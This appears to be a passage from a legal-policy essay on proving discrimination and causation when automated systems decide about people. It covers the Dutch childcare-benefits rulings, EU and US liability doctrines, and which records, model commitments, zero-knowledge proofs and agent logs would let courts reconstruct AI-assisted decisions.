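The gaps in 2018 were smaller but in the same direction. The risk algorithm selected 0.91 per cent of people of foreign origin and 0.16 per cent of others. The label barred a parent from a repayment plan suited to their income. From 2012 to 2019 officials attached it automatically to debts above a certain amount, and a later sample suggested that 94 per cent of the labels were wrong.

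The CJEU requires statistics to show either a considerable gap or a smaller one that persists, but it has given little guidance on what counts as considerable. The Institute imagined equal numbers of people from each group and worked out how many of every 100 people selected would be of foreign origin. The result was 78 for the smallest gap it found among the algorithm, the high-benefit rule and the fraud team, and it judged that gap considerable. For the ordinary checks before the final award, it relied on the gap appearing in both years.

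The Institute checked whether the type of childcare, the number of children or the applicant's sex explained the gaps, and found that none of them did. It did not investigate what caused the gaps. Income is an obvious possible cause, because the allowance depends on it and one of the rules selected people with high allowances. In a claim of indirect discrimination, the office would have to raise such an explanation and prove it.

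The Institute concluded that it would presume indirect discrimination in every individual complaint. The tax authority could rebut the presumption by proving that the gaps came from factors unrelated to origin, or that its methods were justified. Under this approach, a claimant only has to show that discrimination would reasonably explain what happened, not that it is the most likely explanation. The Institute also cited a 2007 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights about Roma pupils in Czech schools. Under that judgment, a court that has found a general disadvantage to a group need not check whether each member was a victim.

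The presumption therefore covers parents whose own odds were quite different. On the table's figures, a parent picked by the algorithm in 2014 could have met the ordinary civil standard from statistics alone if the groups were comparable, but a parent who had only an ordinary check could not. Both got the same presumption because the Institute presumes that the practice disadvantaged people like them, not that they would otherwise have avoided the check.

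### What the tax authority disputed

According to the Dutch tax publication Nextens, the authority now had to answer each complaint with evidence, which the cabinet had wanted to avoid. By October 2024 the Institute had upheld six complaints, and a member of parliament asked why the state was still contesting them. *Vragen van het lid Heite* (Heite and Achahbar, 2024) contains the state secretary's reply.

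According to the reply, every published ruling had found unlawful indirect discrimination on grounds of race, because the authority could not prove that its harsh methods were necessary. The authority had conceded this point in its written defence in the case decided in September 2024. No ruling had found direct discrimination, because the Institute found that the criteria applied to these parents were neutral and that their origin had played no part.

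The state secretary gave several reasons for continuing to answer each complaint separately. The authority learns of a complaint only when the Institute passes it on, and it then has to reconstruct that parent's file. Indirect discrimination is lawful if justified, so each practice needs its own assessment. Parents are also entitled to an individual ruling. She was also asked about a claim that the Institute had stretched the definition of indirect discrimination. Heite and Achahbar report that she said the definition was unchanged, but the Institute had widened the group who benefit from the presumption to include people complaining about other years, people with foreign surnames, and parents of a child of non-Dutch origin.

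That widening is questionable because the Institute had measured none of these things. A Dutch parent with a foreign surname may have faced the same suspicion as an immigrant, but the study cannot show it. The argument for individual defences is weaker for indirect discrimination, where six rulings had the same outcome, than for direct discrimination, where the files made a difference. In an older complaint about a municipal benefit investigation, the file showed that an official had justified inquiries about one man partly by writing that some Somalis in the Netherlands drew benefits while living in England.

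A presumption can also be rebutted. In 2022 a Black student in Amsterdam complained that her university's exam-monitoring software had trouble detecting her face, and the Institute issued an interim ruling in her favour. The university then analysed the log data from her exams. In 2023 the Institute accepted that the software had not put her at a disadvantage, although it criticised how the university had handled her complaint.

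Some Dutch parents still cannot find out what the authority recorded about them. Officials entered the "intent or gross negligence" label as free text in case notes, without standard wording, so a search can miss some labels and return false matches. On 25 November 2026 the Netherlands' highest administrative court ruled that the benefits office must give more information when it has refused payment to parents who suspect they had the label (Raad van State, *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie*, 2026).

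### What the figures can support

In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report commissioned by the Institute, Weerts (2026) concludes that comparing selection rates between groups comes close to the legal test for indirect discrimination if the analyst picks the right outcome, groups and reference population. Figures alone cannot prove discrimination, because a court must still decide whether the practice is justified. The American rule of thumb that a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 is a warning sign has no legal status in the Netherlands.

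An analyst can also test the defendant's explanation. In one of Weerts's examples, a program selects 60 per cent of men and 33 per cent of women. Among applicants with a lot of experience, it selects 80 per cent of both men and women. Among those with little, it selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women. Experience explains most of the gap, and the employer must then show that the job requires it.

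Fraud models are harder to test. An authority knows whether a person broke the rules only if it checked that person, so it cannot reliably calculate how often its model flags innocent people unless it has also checked some people at random. Weerts adds that a model's measured accuracy applies to the group and gives no information about an individual case.

The shifted burden matters most when the model is complex. To justify a gap, the defendant has to show that the part of the model that produces it is relevant and indispensable. Weerts thinks this is difficult, and perhaps impossible, for a complex self-learning model. A claimant who could never have proved how such a model treated her may win because the defendant cannot explain it either.

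The Institute's rulings are not binding and it cannot award damages, so a parent who wants money has to use a compensation scheme or a court.

### Defective software under the new Product Liability Directive

These presumptions help only people who complain of discrimination. A person may instead claim that the software was defective, for example because it misread everybody's documents. The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 covers defective products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was not careless.

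A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must protect trade secrets and limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. It presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
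- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

If the claimant proves a defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. Suppose a program that calculates insulin doses sometimes doubles them, and a patient who used it collapses from low blood sugar. The patient does not have to prove that the program doubled the dose that day. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, perhaps with a log showing that the dose was correct.

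A further presumption covers cases that remain excessively difficult to prove despite disclosure, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. The claimant then has to show only that the defect, the causal link or both are "likely". How much this helps depends on the country. German judges normally have to be convinced of a fact, which takes far more than a 51 per cent probability, so "likely" is a much easier standard to meet. In Ireland, where the ordinary standard is already the balance of probabilities, the presumption may change little.

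Most refused applicants will get nothing from the directive, because it compensates only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. Its preamble excludes claims for purely economic loss or discrimination on their own, so a lost job, a refused loan or a wrongly stopped benefit is not covered. An applicant made ill by a refusal could in principle claim for the illness, but she would have to persuade a court that misjudging an applicant makes a program unsafe.

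In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that might have helped. The Commission said, for example, that a person discriminated against by recruitment software would find it easier to get compensation. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that the defendant had broken a relevant duty, and that the breach had probably influenced the system, courts could have presumed that the breach caused the system's output.

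But the claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused her loss. A court might have presumed that a careless test of the speech recognition explained D.K.'s low score, but she would have had to prove that the score cost her the promotion. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

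### Liability for raising a risk

British judges themselves relaxed the causation rule for mesothelioma, a cancer usually caused by asbestos. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several workers had inhaled asbestos dust through the carelessness of more than one employer. Nobody could tell which employer's dust had started a man's cancer, so every employer would have escaped liability under the but-for test. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. Otherwise, workers could not have enforced the duty to protect them from asbestos when more than one employer had broken it.

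In 2006 the same court decided that each employer should pay only in proportion to its share of the risk. Parliament reversed that for mesothelioma within months, so a victim can again recover full compensation from any one employer.

*Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011) concerned Enid Costello, who worked in the offices of a steel drum factory and died of mesothelioma. A judge estimated that dust from the factory had raised her risk from 24 in a million, due to asbestos in the general environment, to about 28.4 in a million. On those figures, the probability that the factory caused her cancer was about 15 per cent. Her family would have lost under the doubling rule, but the UK Supreme Court held the employer liable for the whole loss.

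By that reasoning, an applicant would need to show only that an employer's faulty model had materially raised her risk of rejection. British courts are unlikely to extend it to her case. They have treated *Fairchild* as an exception for cases where science cannot identify the cause, and the cause of a rejection is often unknown only because nobody kept the file.

The California Supreme Court dealt with a different gap in proof in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell blamed her tumour on DES, a synthetic hormone her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, and she did not know which one had made her mother's pills. The court held that if she sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES sold, each would have to pay a part of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.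 Over many such cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done.

Sindell still had to prove that DES had caused her tumour. Market share liability would help a job applicant who could prove that faulty screening software had cost her a job but could not identify whose software it was. Few applicants are in that position, because they know which employer rejected them and the employer knows who supplied its software. The rule also depended on the DES pills being interchangeable, and hiring models are not.

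### A tenth of a job each

Applicants who cannot prove that they lost a job may be able to claim for the lost chance of one. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), Eva Chaplin was one of 50 finalists in a contest for 12 theatrical engagements, and the organiser failed to give her a proper opportunity to attend the final interviews. She could not show that she would have won, but the English Court of Appeal upheld the jury's award of £100 for the lost chance. The House of Lords has refused to compensate patients for lost chances in medical cases. A patient whose chance of being cured fell from 42 to 25 per cent after a doctor's mistake received nothing for the difference.

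In the United States, Judge Richard Posner recommended the approach for promotions in *Doll v. Brown* (1996), a federal appeals case brought by an employee of the Department of Veterans Affairs. He thought lost-chance awards were particularly suited to competitions, where the outcome is uncertain from the start. The parties had not argued the theory and the court did not apply it, but in 2001 the same court approved damages calculated this way for Illinois state police officers.

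Suppose a faulty model wrongly screens out 100 applicants, and one in ten of those who pass the screen is hired for a job worth $50,000 more than the applicant's next best option. If nothing else distinguishes the 100, each lost a one-in-ten chance of being hired. About ten of them would have been hired and so lost $50,000 each, and the other 90 or so would have been turned down later anyway.

| Rule | Each applicant gets | The ten who lost a job get | The other 90 get | Employer pays |
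|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary civil standard | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Presumption that each lost a job, not rebutted | $50,000 | $500,000 | $4,500,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Lost chance | $5,000 | $50,000 | $450,000 | $500,000 |

The second row shows the result the *Teamsters* presumption would produce if the employer had no records to rebut it. Only the lost-chance rule makes the employer pay for the harm it caused.

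The one-in-ten chance of being hired has to be calculated with the 100 included. If the employer hired 40 of the 400 people who passed, one in ten is the rate without them. Had the 100 also passed, 500 people would have competed for the same 40 jobs, each with an 8 per cent chance. The 100 would therefore have lost eight jobs between them, not ten.

One objection to a lost-chance award is that everybody gets the wrong amount. The 90 who lost no job each get $5,000 too much, and the ten who lost one each get $45,000 too little, so the errors total $900,000. If the court paid nobody, the errors would total only $500,000. A court that wanted to minimise the total error would therefore keep the ordinary standard.

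But under the ordinary standard the whole error falls on the applicants. Most people who pass a first screen are not hired, so an employer could unlawfully screen out any number of them without ever owing damages for a lost job. Lost-chance awards make the employer's total liability correct, though not each applicant's award, and so give the employer a reason to repair the model. The 90 arguably did lose something too, because before anybody knew who would be hired, each of the 100 had a chance worth $5,000, and the employer took it away.

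Better evidence makes the awards more accurate. Suppose the records show that 20 of the 100 were strong candidates with a 40 per cent chance each, and the other 80 had a 2.5 per cent chance each. The group still lost ten jobs, but the strong candidates now get $20,000 each and the others $1,250. The sum of overpayments and underpayments falls from $900,000 to $675,000, and the employer still pays $500,000.

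It is hard to prove that the defendant destroyed a person's chance when even the screening result is uncertain. In an earlier example, the model rejected 800 people, of whom only 100 would otherwise have passed. A fully proportional rule would multiply the two probabilities, so each of the 800 would receive an eighth of a tenth of the job's value, or $625, and the employer would again pay $500,000. But 790 of the people paid would have lost no job, and the cost of handling such small claims could easily exceed the payments.

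EU law uses a cruder division. Nils Draehmpaehl applied to a German property company that had advertised for a female assistant, and he got no reply. In his case, the CJEU held in 1997 that national law could cap compensation at three months' salary for applicants who would not have got the job even without discrimination, but not for those who would have. The employer has to prove which group an applicant belongs to, because it has all the applications. So an applicant who would have been rejected anyway can still be compensated for the discrimination itself, and an employer that cannot reconstruct its choice may lose the protection of the cap.

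### Fixed sums or individual proof in the Netherlands

The Dutch government faces the same choice on a much larger scale in compensating the childcare parents. It offers fixed sums for kinds of loss that many families suffered, and an individual calculation for parents who want one. According to a government document published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, the fixed offers mostly presume causation, while parents who choose the individual calculation must make causation plausible. For many of them, the individual figure will probably be lower than the fixed sum, and they cannot switch back afterwards.

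Fixed sums overpay some people, as the lost-chance example would suggest. One family received almost €700,000 before a court found that, based on what is now known, it had not been a victim, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* (2026). The government has since tried to match the fixed sums more closely to the harm. A letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, lists as factors how much the authority wrongly reclaimed, for how long, and how much the parent repaid.

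Individual proof is possible but slow. In 2023 a court in Almelo ruled that the state had acted unlawfully towards a couple from Nijverdal, whom officials had wrongly treated as fraudsters and ordered to repay tens of thousands of euros. Three years later an independent examination concluded that the affair had caused the psychological problems of the parents and their children. According to Hart van Nederland's *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders* (2026), their lawyer told a newspaper that nobody had established such a link in a Dutch civil case before.

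On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague published a ruling in a case brought by the children of another affected parent. The court held the state liable for the harm they had suffered. On 3 December, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked the government questions about the ruling (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

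## What an AI system would have to record

Courts fall back on presumptions and fixed sums when nobody can reconstruct a decision. An organisation that decides by software can usually reconstruct its decisions if it saves what the software used at the time. It needs to save records relevant to the three things a claimant has to prove: exposure, a wrong, and specific causation.

| Record | What it helps to prove | What fails without it |
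|---|---|---|
| An entry linking the person to a run of the model, with the date | Exposure: the model scored this person | The organisation can deny using the software, and nobody can check |
| Who received the output, and whether they opened it | Exposure: the score reached the decision maker | A score that settled the matter looks the same as one that nobody read |
| The inputs, and the documents or recordings they came from | A wrong: an error about the person | A stranger's conviction or a misheard answer leaves no trace |
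| Protected characteristics of all applicants, stored apart from their applications but linked to their scores | A wrong: discrimination | An expert has to guess who belongs to which group |
| The exact model version, with its settings and instructions | Causation: the score without the wrong | A re-run tests a different model |
| The threshold, or the number of places and everybody's files | Causation: whether the corrected score would have passed | Nobody knows whether a corrected score of 63 was enough |
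| The random seed (the number that starts the model's random draws), or the probability of each answer | Causation, if the model draws at random | A changed result may be luck |
| Who made the final decision, when, and why | Causation: whether a better score would have changed that decision | The evidence stops at the score |

Keeping the original material matters as much as keeping the inputs. If software did score D.K.'s interview, a saved transcript alone would make it look as though she had answered badly, and only the recording would show that the software had mistranscribed her answers.

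Data on protected groups is often missing. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, examined 15 American enforcement actions, including the suits against Workday, SafeRent and State Farm. Their list of five problems that researchers should work on includes this missing data and barriers to getting information at all.

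The human part of a decision is the hardest to record well. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough when people and software decide together, because many failures come from unclear roles and poor oversight. Small firms often offer an organisation chart as evidence of human oversight, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Real evidence would be a record that names a reviewer with the authority to decide and shows what that person did. Timestamps can also help, since a recruiter who rejected 200 applicants in ten minutes spent an average of three seconds on each and probably relied on the model's scores.

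### What current law requires

The EU AI Act has the broadest logging rule, but legislators wrote it to help companies and regulators notice dangerous systems. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that a high-risk system be able to automatically record events relevant to identifying risks or monitoring its use, throughout its lifetime. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. The article has no such list for hiring or credit, so a provider could argue that it complies without recording which applicant received which score.

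Article 26 of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months. Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the same minimum for providers of these systems. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Providers must also keep technical documentation of the system for ten years, but it need not include a working copy.

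These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also postponed the rule that defines high-risk systems, so employers and banks may resist requests for explanations under Article 86 until December 2027.

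The Act will cover a system on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and the provider can keep selling copies of the unchanged product. An employer that buys an unchanged 2026 hiring product in 2029 may therefore have no duty under the Act to keep the product's logs. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

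Under the 2026 amendments, bodies that enforce discrimination law request documents from the national authority that supervises AI products, which must obtain them from the company where necessary. A body like the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights could use this power, but an individual claimant cannot.

California's rules are closer to what a rejected applicant needs. They took effect on 1 October 2025, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) requires employers to keep employment records for four years instead of two. The records include selection criteria and "automated-decision system data", which covers both anything the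 system used or produced in assessing applicants and the data that developers used to customise it for the employer.

Once an employer knows of a complaint, it must keep all relevant records until the case is over, including the applications and system data of everyone who sought the same job. An expert could use these records to work out a corrected ranking. The rules also treat an agent that screens applicants for an employer as an employer, so the duty may apply directly to some software vendors.

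The California text does not mention the model, so an employer could keep every input and score and still have no model to re-run. It requires data on applicants' race, sex and national origin but not age or disability, so it would not have supplied the ages missing from Workday's data. Employers may also keep statistical summaries instead of the original forms. An expert could see from a summary that few Black applicants applied, but could not match each applicant's race to their score.

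Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It replaced a broader AI law that never took effect. When Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) appeared, a legal challenge by the company x.AI could still have delayed the new law. The law requires an organisation to write to a person within 30 days of an adverse outcome, describing the decision and the software's role in it. The person can then ask for the system's name, version number and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. These details would help considerably to prove exposure, and an expert would know which version to ask for.

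Organisations must keep the records that show they complied for three years after the decision, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. For developers, the three years start when the record is created, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. If a developer documents a version of its system in January 2027 and an employer uses it to reject someone in December 2029, the developer may delete its record in January 2030, while the employer must keep its own until December 2032. Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties, although people can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination law.

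California's privacy regulations on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law, but the two use very different thresholds for which systems they cover (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A company may therefore owe a person disclosure under one state's rules but not the other's.

### Records that can lawfully disappear first

A record helps only if it still exists when the person sues. This table compares the minimum retention period with the time a claimant has to sue.

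| Decision | Minimum retention | Time to act | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US job, federal employment law | 1 year | 180 or 300 days to complain to the EEOC | None |
| US job, race claim under the 1866 statute | 1 year | Usually the state's deadline for personal injury suits, often 2 or 3 years | 1 or 2 years |
| Job in California, state law | 4 years | 3 years to complain to the state | None |
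| US consumer credit | 25 months from the notice of the decision | 5 years to sue | Almost 3 years |
| Job in Germany, AI Act logs | 6 months | 2 months to claim from the employer, then 3 to sue | None |
| Job in France, AI Act logs | 6 months | 5 years from discovering the discrimination | 4½ years or more |

If Nora's lender refused her in January 2027, it could delete her application and its assessment in early 2029, though she could still sue at the end of 2031. A French applicant who learned from a newspaper, three years after her rejection, that the hiring model was biased could still sue in time, but the logs might have been deleted long before.

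The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short even for people who act quickly. D.K. received her rejection in August 2024, and her lawyers filed their complaint in March 2025. The Dutch study of childcare benefits, published in 2022, used records from 2014. The AI Act also requires a period appropriate to the system's purpose, so a court might decide that hiring logs should be kept for as long as applicants can bring claims, but the Act does not mention claims.

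When a suit covers many years, employers may have deleted the earliest records before anyone sued. The age claim against Workday reaches back to September 2020, but Derek Mobley did not sue until February 2023. An employer that kept records for only the federal one-year minimum could have deleted an October 2020 application in October 2021, sixteen months before he sued.

American courts can punish a party for losing electronic records only if it should have kept them because it expected a lawsuit. A judge may tell the jury to presume that a lost record was unfavourable to the party that lost it, but only if that party meant to deprive the other side of it. Routine deletion before anyone has complained usually carries no penalty.

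### Fixing a model before anyone disputes it

The organisation has to save the model's weights, the original file, the data produced at each step from that file to the score, and the versions of the software that ran each step. An input such as "years of unbroken experience" comes from another program, which reads the résumé and counts the years. If developers later change that program, the same résumé can produce a different input, and re-running the model may not reproduce the original score.

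A claimant may also suspect that the organisation altered the model after she complained, for example by removing an 8-point deduction. In a 2017 law review article, *Accountable Algorithms*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and six co-authors recommended dealing with this by cryptographic commitment, which works like depositing a sealed envelope. A lender could do it as follows:

1. Save the model as a file and add a long random number to it.
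2. Run the result through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters.
3. Deposit the string with a regulator, which dates it, before using the model.
4. Print the string on the record of every decision and on the letter to the applicant.
5. In a dispute, give the file and the random number to the court's expert, who calculates the string again and compares.

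Changing a single weight would produce a completely different string. In practice nobody can construct another file with the same string, so a match shows that the file has not changed since the deposit. The random number prevents a competitor from discovering the model by trying millions of plausible scoring formulas until one produces the published string.

A dishonest lender could deposit strings for several models and later produce whichever model looked best. The string in Nora's refusal letter prevents this by tying her decision to one model. But it would not prove that the lender ran that model on her file. And if the lender lost its copy of the model, nobody could recover it from the string.

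Kroll and his co-authors also considered decisions that depend on chance, such as the American lottery for immigrant visas. An official who controls the random numbers could repeat the draw until a friend wins. Under their approach, the agency commits to a secret number in advance and then combines it with a public number that it cannot predict or control. Anyone can later check that it made only one draw.

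### Proving a score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Nora's lender could use one to prove that the model behind the string in her letter gives her file 92 points. The lender would rewrite the model as a long list of equations in whole numbers, run it on her file and keep every intermediate result. A cryptographic program would then turn the calculation into a short proof, which the court's expert could check using only the string, Nora's file and the score. The check would almost certainly fail if the lender had used a different model or altered any step.

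The lender could then prove that the same model gives 102 points to the same file with her marital status changed, which would give her evidence of causation without showing her the formula. A court would still have to limit the number of altered files, because with a model this simple, her own score plus one altered score for each input would reveal all four weights.

The time needed to prove a model's result depends mostly on the size of the model. In 2020 Jiaheng Zhang and colleagues proved the results of a decision tree, a branching set of yes-or-no questions, for 5,000 records in 250 seconds, or a twentieth of a second each. Many credit models add up the results of hundreds of trees. If the time grew in proportion to the number of trees, a model with 500 trees would need about 25 seconds per person.

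Language models cost far more. Developers measure their size in parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues reported in *zkLLM* that they could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Three systems published in 2025 give a range of costs:

- zkGPT took under 25 seconds for GPT-2, a model from 2019 whose smallest version has about 124 million parameters.
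- ZKTorch took roughly 20 minutes for GPT-J, which has 6 billion.
- zkPyTorch took 150 seconds for each fragment of text from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion, so an answer of 100 fragments would need about four hours.

The teams used different hardware, so the times are not directly comparable. If *zkLLM*'s time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 19 hours, and memory might be a bigger obstacle. But an organisation would not have to prove every decision, and 19 hours of computing is not much in a three-year lawsuit, provided that the organisation still has the model.

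These systems round a model's numbers to fit them into whole-number equations. The rounding would not matter to Nora, who was 8 points short, but it could change the result for someone who missed the threshold by a hundredth of a point. An organisation can avoid the problem by using the rounded model for its real decisions as well. No proof of this kind shows that the file was accurate or that the model was lawful.

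### A neutral expert

Many courts can get the same answer without new cryptography by appointing an expert whom neither side controls. American federal judges can do this under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, and the Vienna court used an expert in CK's case against Dun & Bradstreet.

The judge would first order the organisation to stop deleting relevant records and name the people who may see the model. The expert would check the model against its string, if it has one, and reproduce the original score. The expert would then make only the changes the parties had asked for, such as removing the deduction for being unmarried, and report the new scores without ever showing the claimant the weights.

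The Houston teachers' case showed that the expert needs a working copy of the model and everyone's data, not just the code. An expert who charged $20,000 might be worth paying for in a class action or when someone has lost a career, but not over one refused loan.

Judges already use neutral outsiders, such as the administrator in the suit against Workday, for simpler checks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025) would keep Workday's customer list confidential but not treat it as conclusive, because either side could ask the court to decide whether a customer had used the AI features. If the list proved incomplete, Workday would pay for the administrator to check the excluded applicants again. These checks did not require the model, because the only issue was whether applicants had been exposed to the AI features.

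### Hosted models, language models and agents

Many employers use a language model that runs on another company's computers. The employer cannot save a copy, and the company may withdraw the model before a case begins. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as it exists. Those models could in principle be run again, but a claimant would still need a court order or Anthropic's cooperation. The employer can at least record the exact dated version of the model, its own instructions to the model and the complete output.

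If the original model is gone, an expert can test a substitute on saved decisions. Suppose the employer kept 1,000 files with their results, and a successor model reaches the same result on 950 of them but on only 60 of the 100 closest to the threshold. The substitute is then weak evidence about a claimant who narrowly failed, despite its high overall agreement with the original.

Recording the random seed helps in some cases. Suppose software rejects D.K. whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below the model's probability of rejecting her, which is 0.7 with the faulty transcript and 0.2 with an accurate one. If the saved number is 0.45, the software rejects her with the faulty transcript and accepts her with the accurate one. If it is 0.15, the software rejects her with either transcript. The saved number therefore lets the expert say whether the transcript's errors caused the rejection,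 rather than only that they had at least a 71 per cent probability of causing it.

Reusing the saved random numbers works when the model makes a single draw. A language model makes a draw for every fragment of text, and once one word differs, the remaining saved numbers apply to different text. The seed can still help show that the original output is genuine, but the expert needs many runs with each transcript.

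AI agents require the most records because they carry out a task in many steps. An agent that screens applicants might read a résumé, search the web, request a background check and get an assessment from another agent. The employer would have to save every instruction and reply, including copies of the web pages, which may change later. An expert could then replay the saved steps up to the mistake, correct it and run the agent from there.

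The replay may not get far, because after the correction the agent may open a page it never opened the first time, and the record will have no copy of it. Small variations also add up. If an agent has a 98 per cent chance of repeating each step exactly, it has only a 67 per cent chance of repeating all of a 20-step task.

### When several firms hold the parts

One hiring decision can involve an employer, a recruitment platform, a model company and a background-check firm. Each may keep a complete log of its own work under its own reference number, and nobody may be able to match the logs to one another. The plaintiffs suing Workday have faced a version of this problem.

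The AI Act could create the same difficulty, because it requires providers and users to keep only the logs they control. If a platform sends résumés to another company's language model, the platform and the employer may both lack control of that company's logs.

Firms could largely solve this by contract. Every firm would record the same reference number for a decision and save a hash of whatever it received and sent. An expert could then find the four logs, see whether they agree, and identify where an error entered. Buyers would also need the right to demand the records from their suppliers. Legislators could require such terms, much as California extends the duty beyond the employer by treating screening agents as employers.

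### Cost, privacy and secrecy

Businesses object that rules like these cost too much, particularly for small firms. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that Colorado's officials had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs. He asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, or a period without enforcement. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations urged Colorado to strengthen the rules.

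Storage is a small part of the cost of keeping records. Suppose it costs two cents per gigabyte a month, and an employer has 10,000 applicants a year. Keeping 50 kilobytes of text on each applicant for four years takes 2 gigabytes, which costs four cents a month. If each applicant also records 100 megabytes of video, the total is about $80 a month. A copy of a language model with 70 billion parameters takes around 140 gigabytes, which costs less than $3 a month to store.

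Staff time is probably the larger expense, and Crenshaw is right that officials should estimate it. Most small employers buy their software, so a vendor could build one logging system for thousands of them. Large banks also have experience with this work. O'Shaughnessy describes guidance from American regulators that encouraged banks to document their models' design choices, data sources and assumptions, and to have independent staff challenge the models. But the guidance was flexible and nonbinding, and it concerned the quality of models rather than individual customers.

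Privacy is a more serious objection. An employer that follows these recommendations would hold years of interviews with people it never hired, along with records of their race or disability, and a hacker could steal all of it. European law generally forbids organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it, with an exception for data needed for legal claims.

Giving people their own records would solve part of the problem. The employer could send D.K. a copy of her interview, keep the copy's hash, and delete the video after a few months. If she sued, the hash would prove that her copy was the video the software had scored. This would not work for people who lose their copy, or for the files of the other applicants in a ranking.

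Group data is harder to handle, because one person's copy is useless on its own. California has employers collect it on a form separate from the application and forbids them to use it to discriminate. The EU's 2026 amendments let companies process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to find and correct bias if no other data would work. Nobody else may have access, and the company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

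If a company finds that its model disadvantages an ethnic minority and fixes the model, it must then delete the ethnic data. The people whom the old model rejected lose the best evidence of what happened to them. A court might be able to order the company to disclose the data, but only while it exists. The company could keep an anonymous table of pass rates by group, which might be enough to shift the burden of proof under EU law. The deletion rule does not cover sex or age, which the GDPR does not class as sensitive.

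Trade secrecy is the easiest objection to answer, because a neutral expert or a zero-knowledge proof can test a model without publishing it. The courts in CK's case and in Idaho both preferred restricted disclosure to none.

### Do records mainly help defendants?

In the example of the 800 rejected applicants, re-running the model helped 100 of them and defeated the claims of the other 700. The Amsterdam university used its own logs to win its exam-monitoring case. A claimant's lawyer might reasonably conclude that claimants are better off without logs.

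Whether records help claimants depends on who carries the burden of proof. If the claimants carry it, all 800 lose without records, and 100 of them can win with records. If the court presumes that the employer harmed each of them, as in *Teamsters*, all 800 may win without records and only 100 with them. Employers that face such a presumption therefore have a good reason to keep records voluntarily. Without the presumption, they have a reason to delete records as soon as the law allows, so a legal duty to keep them matters most where claimants carry the burden.

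A duty to keep records is also stronger if breaking it helps the claimant. The Tyson workers could rely on averages because the company had not kept the records the law required. The AI Act and Colorado's law punish poor record-keeping with fines, which go to public authorities. A legislature could add a rule that if an organisation fails to keep a required record, the court presumes the claimant is right about any fact the record would have settled.

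Organisations also write their own logs, and can make them look good. An employer might have recruiters tick a box confirming that they reviewed each application independently. Automatic records, such as how long each file was open and how often the recruiter departed from the model's ranking, are harder to manipulate. If the recruiter followed the ranking in 998 of 1,000 cases, a ticked box is weak evidence of independent judgment.

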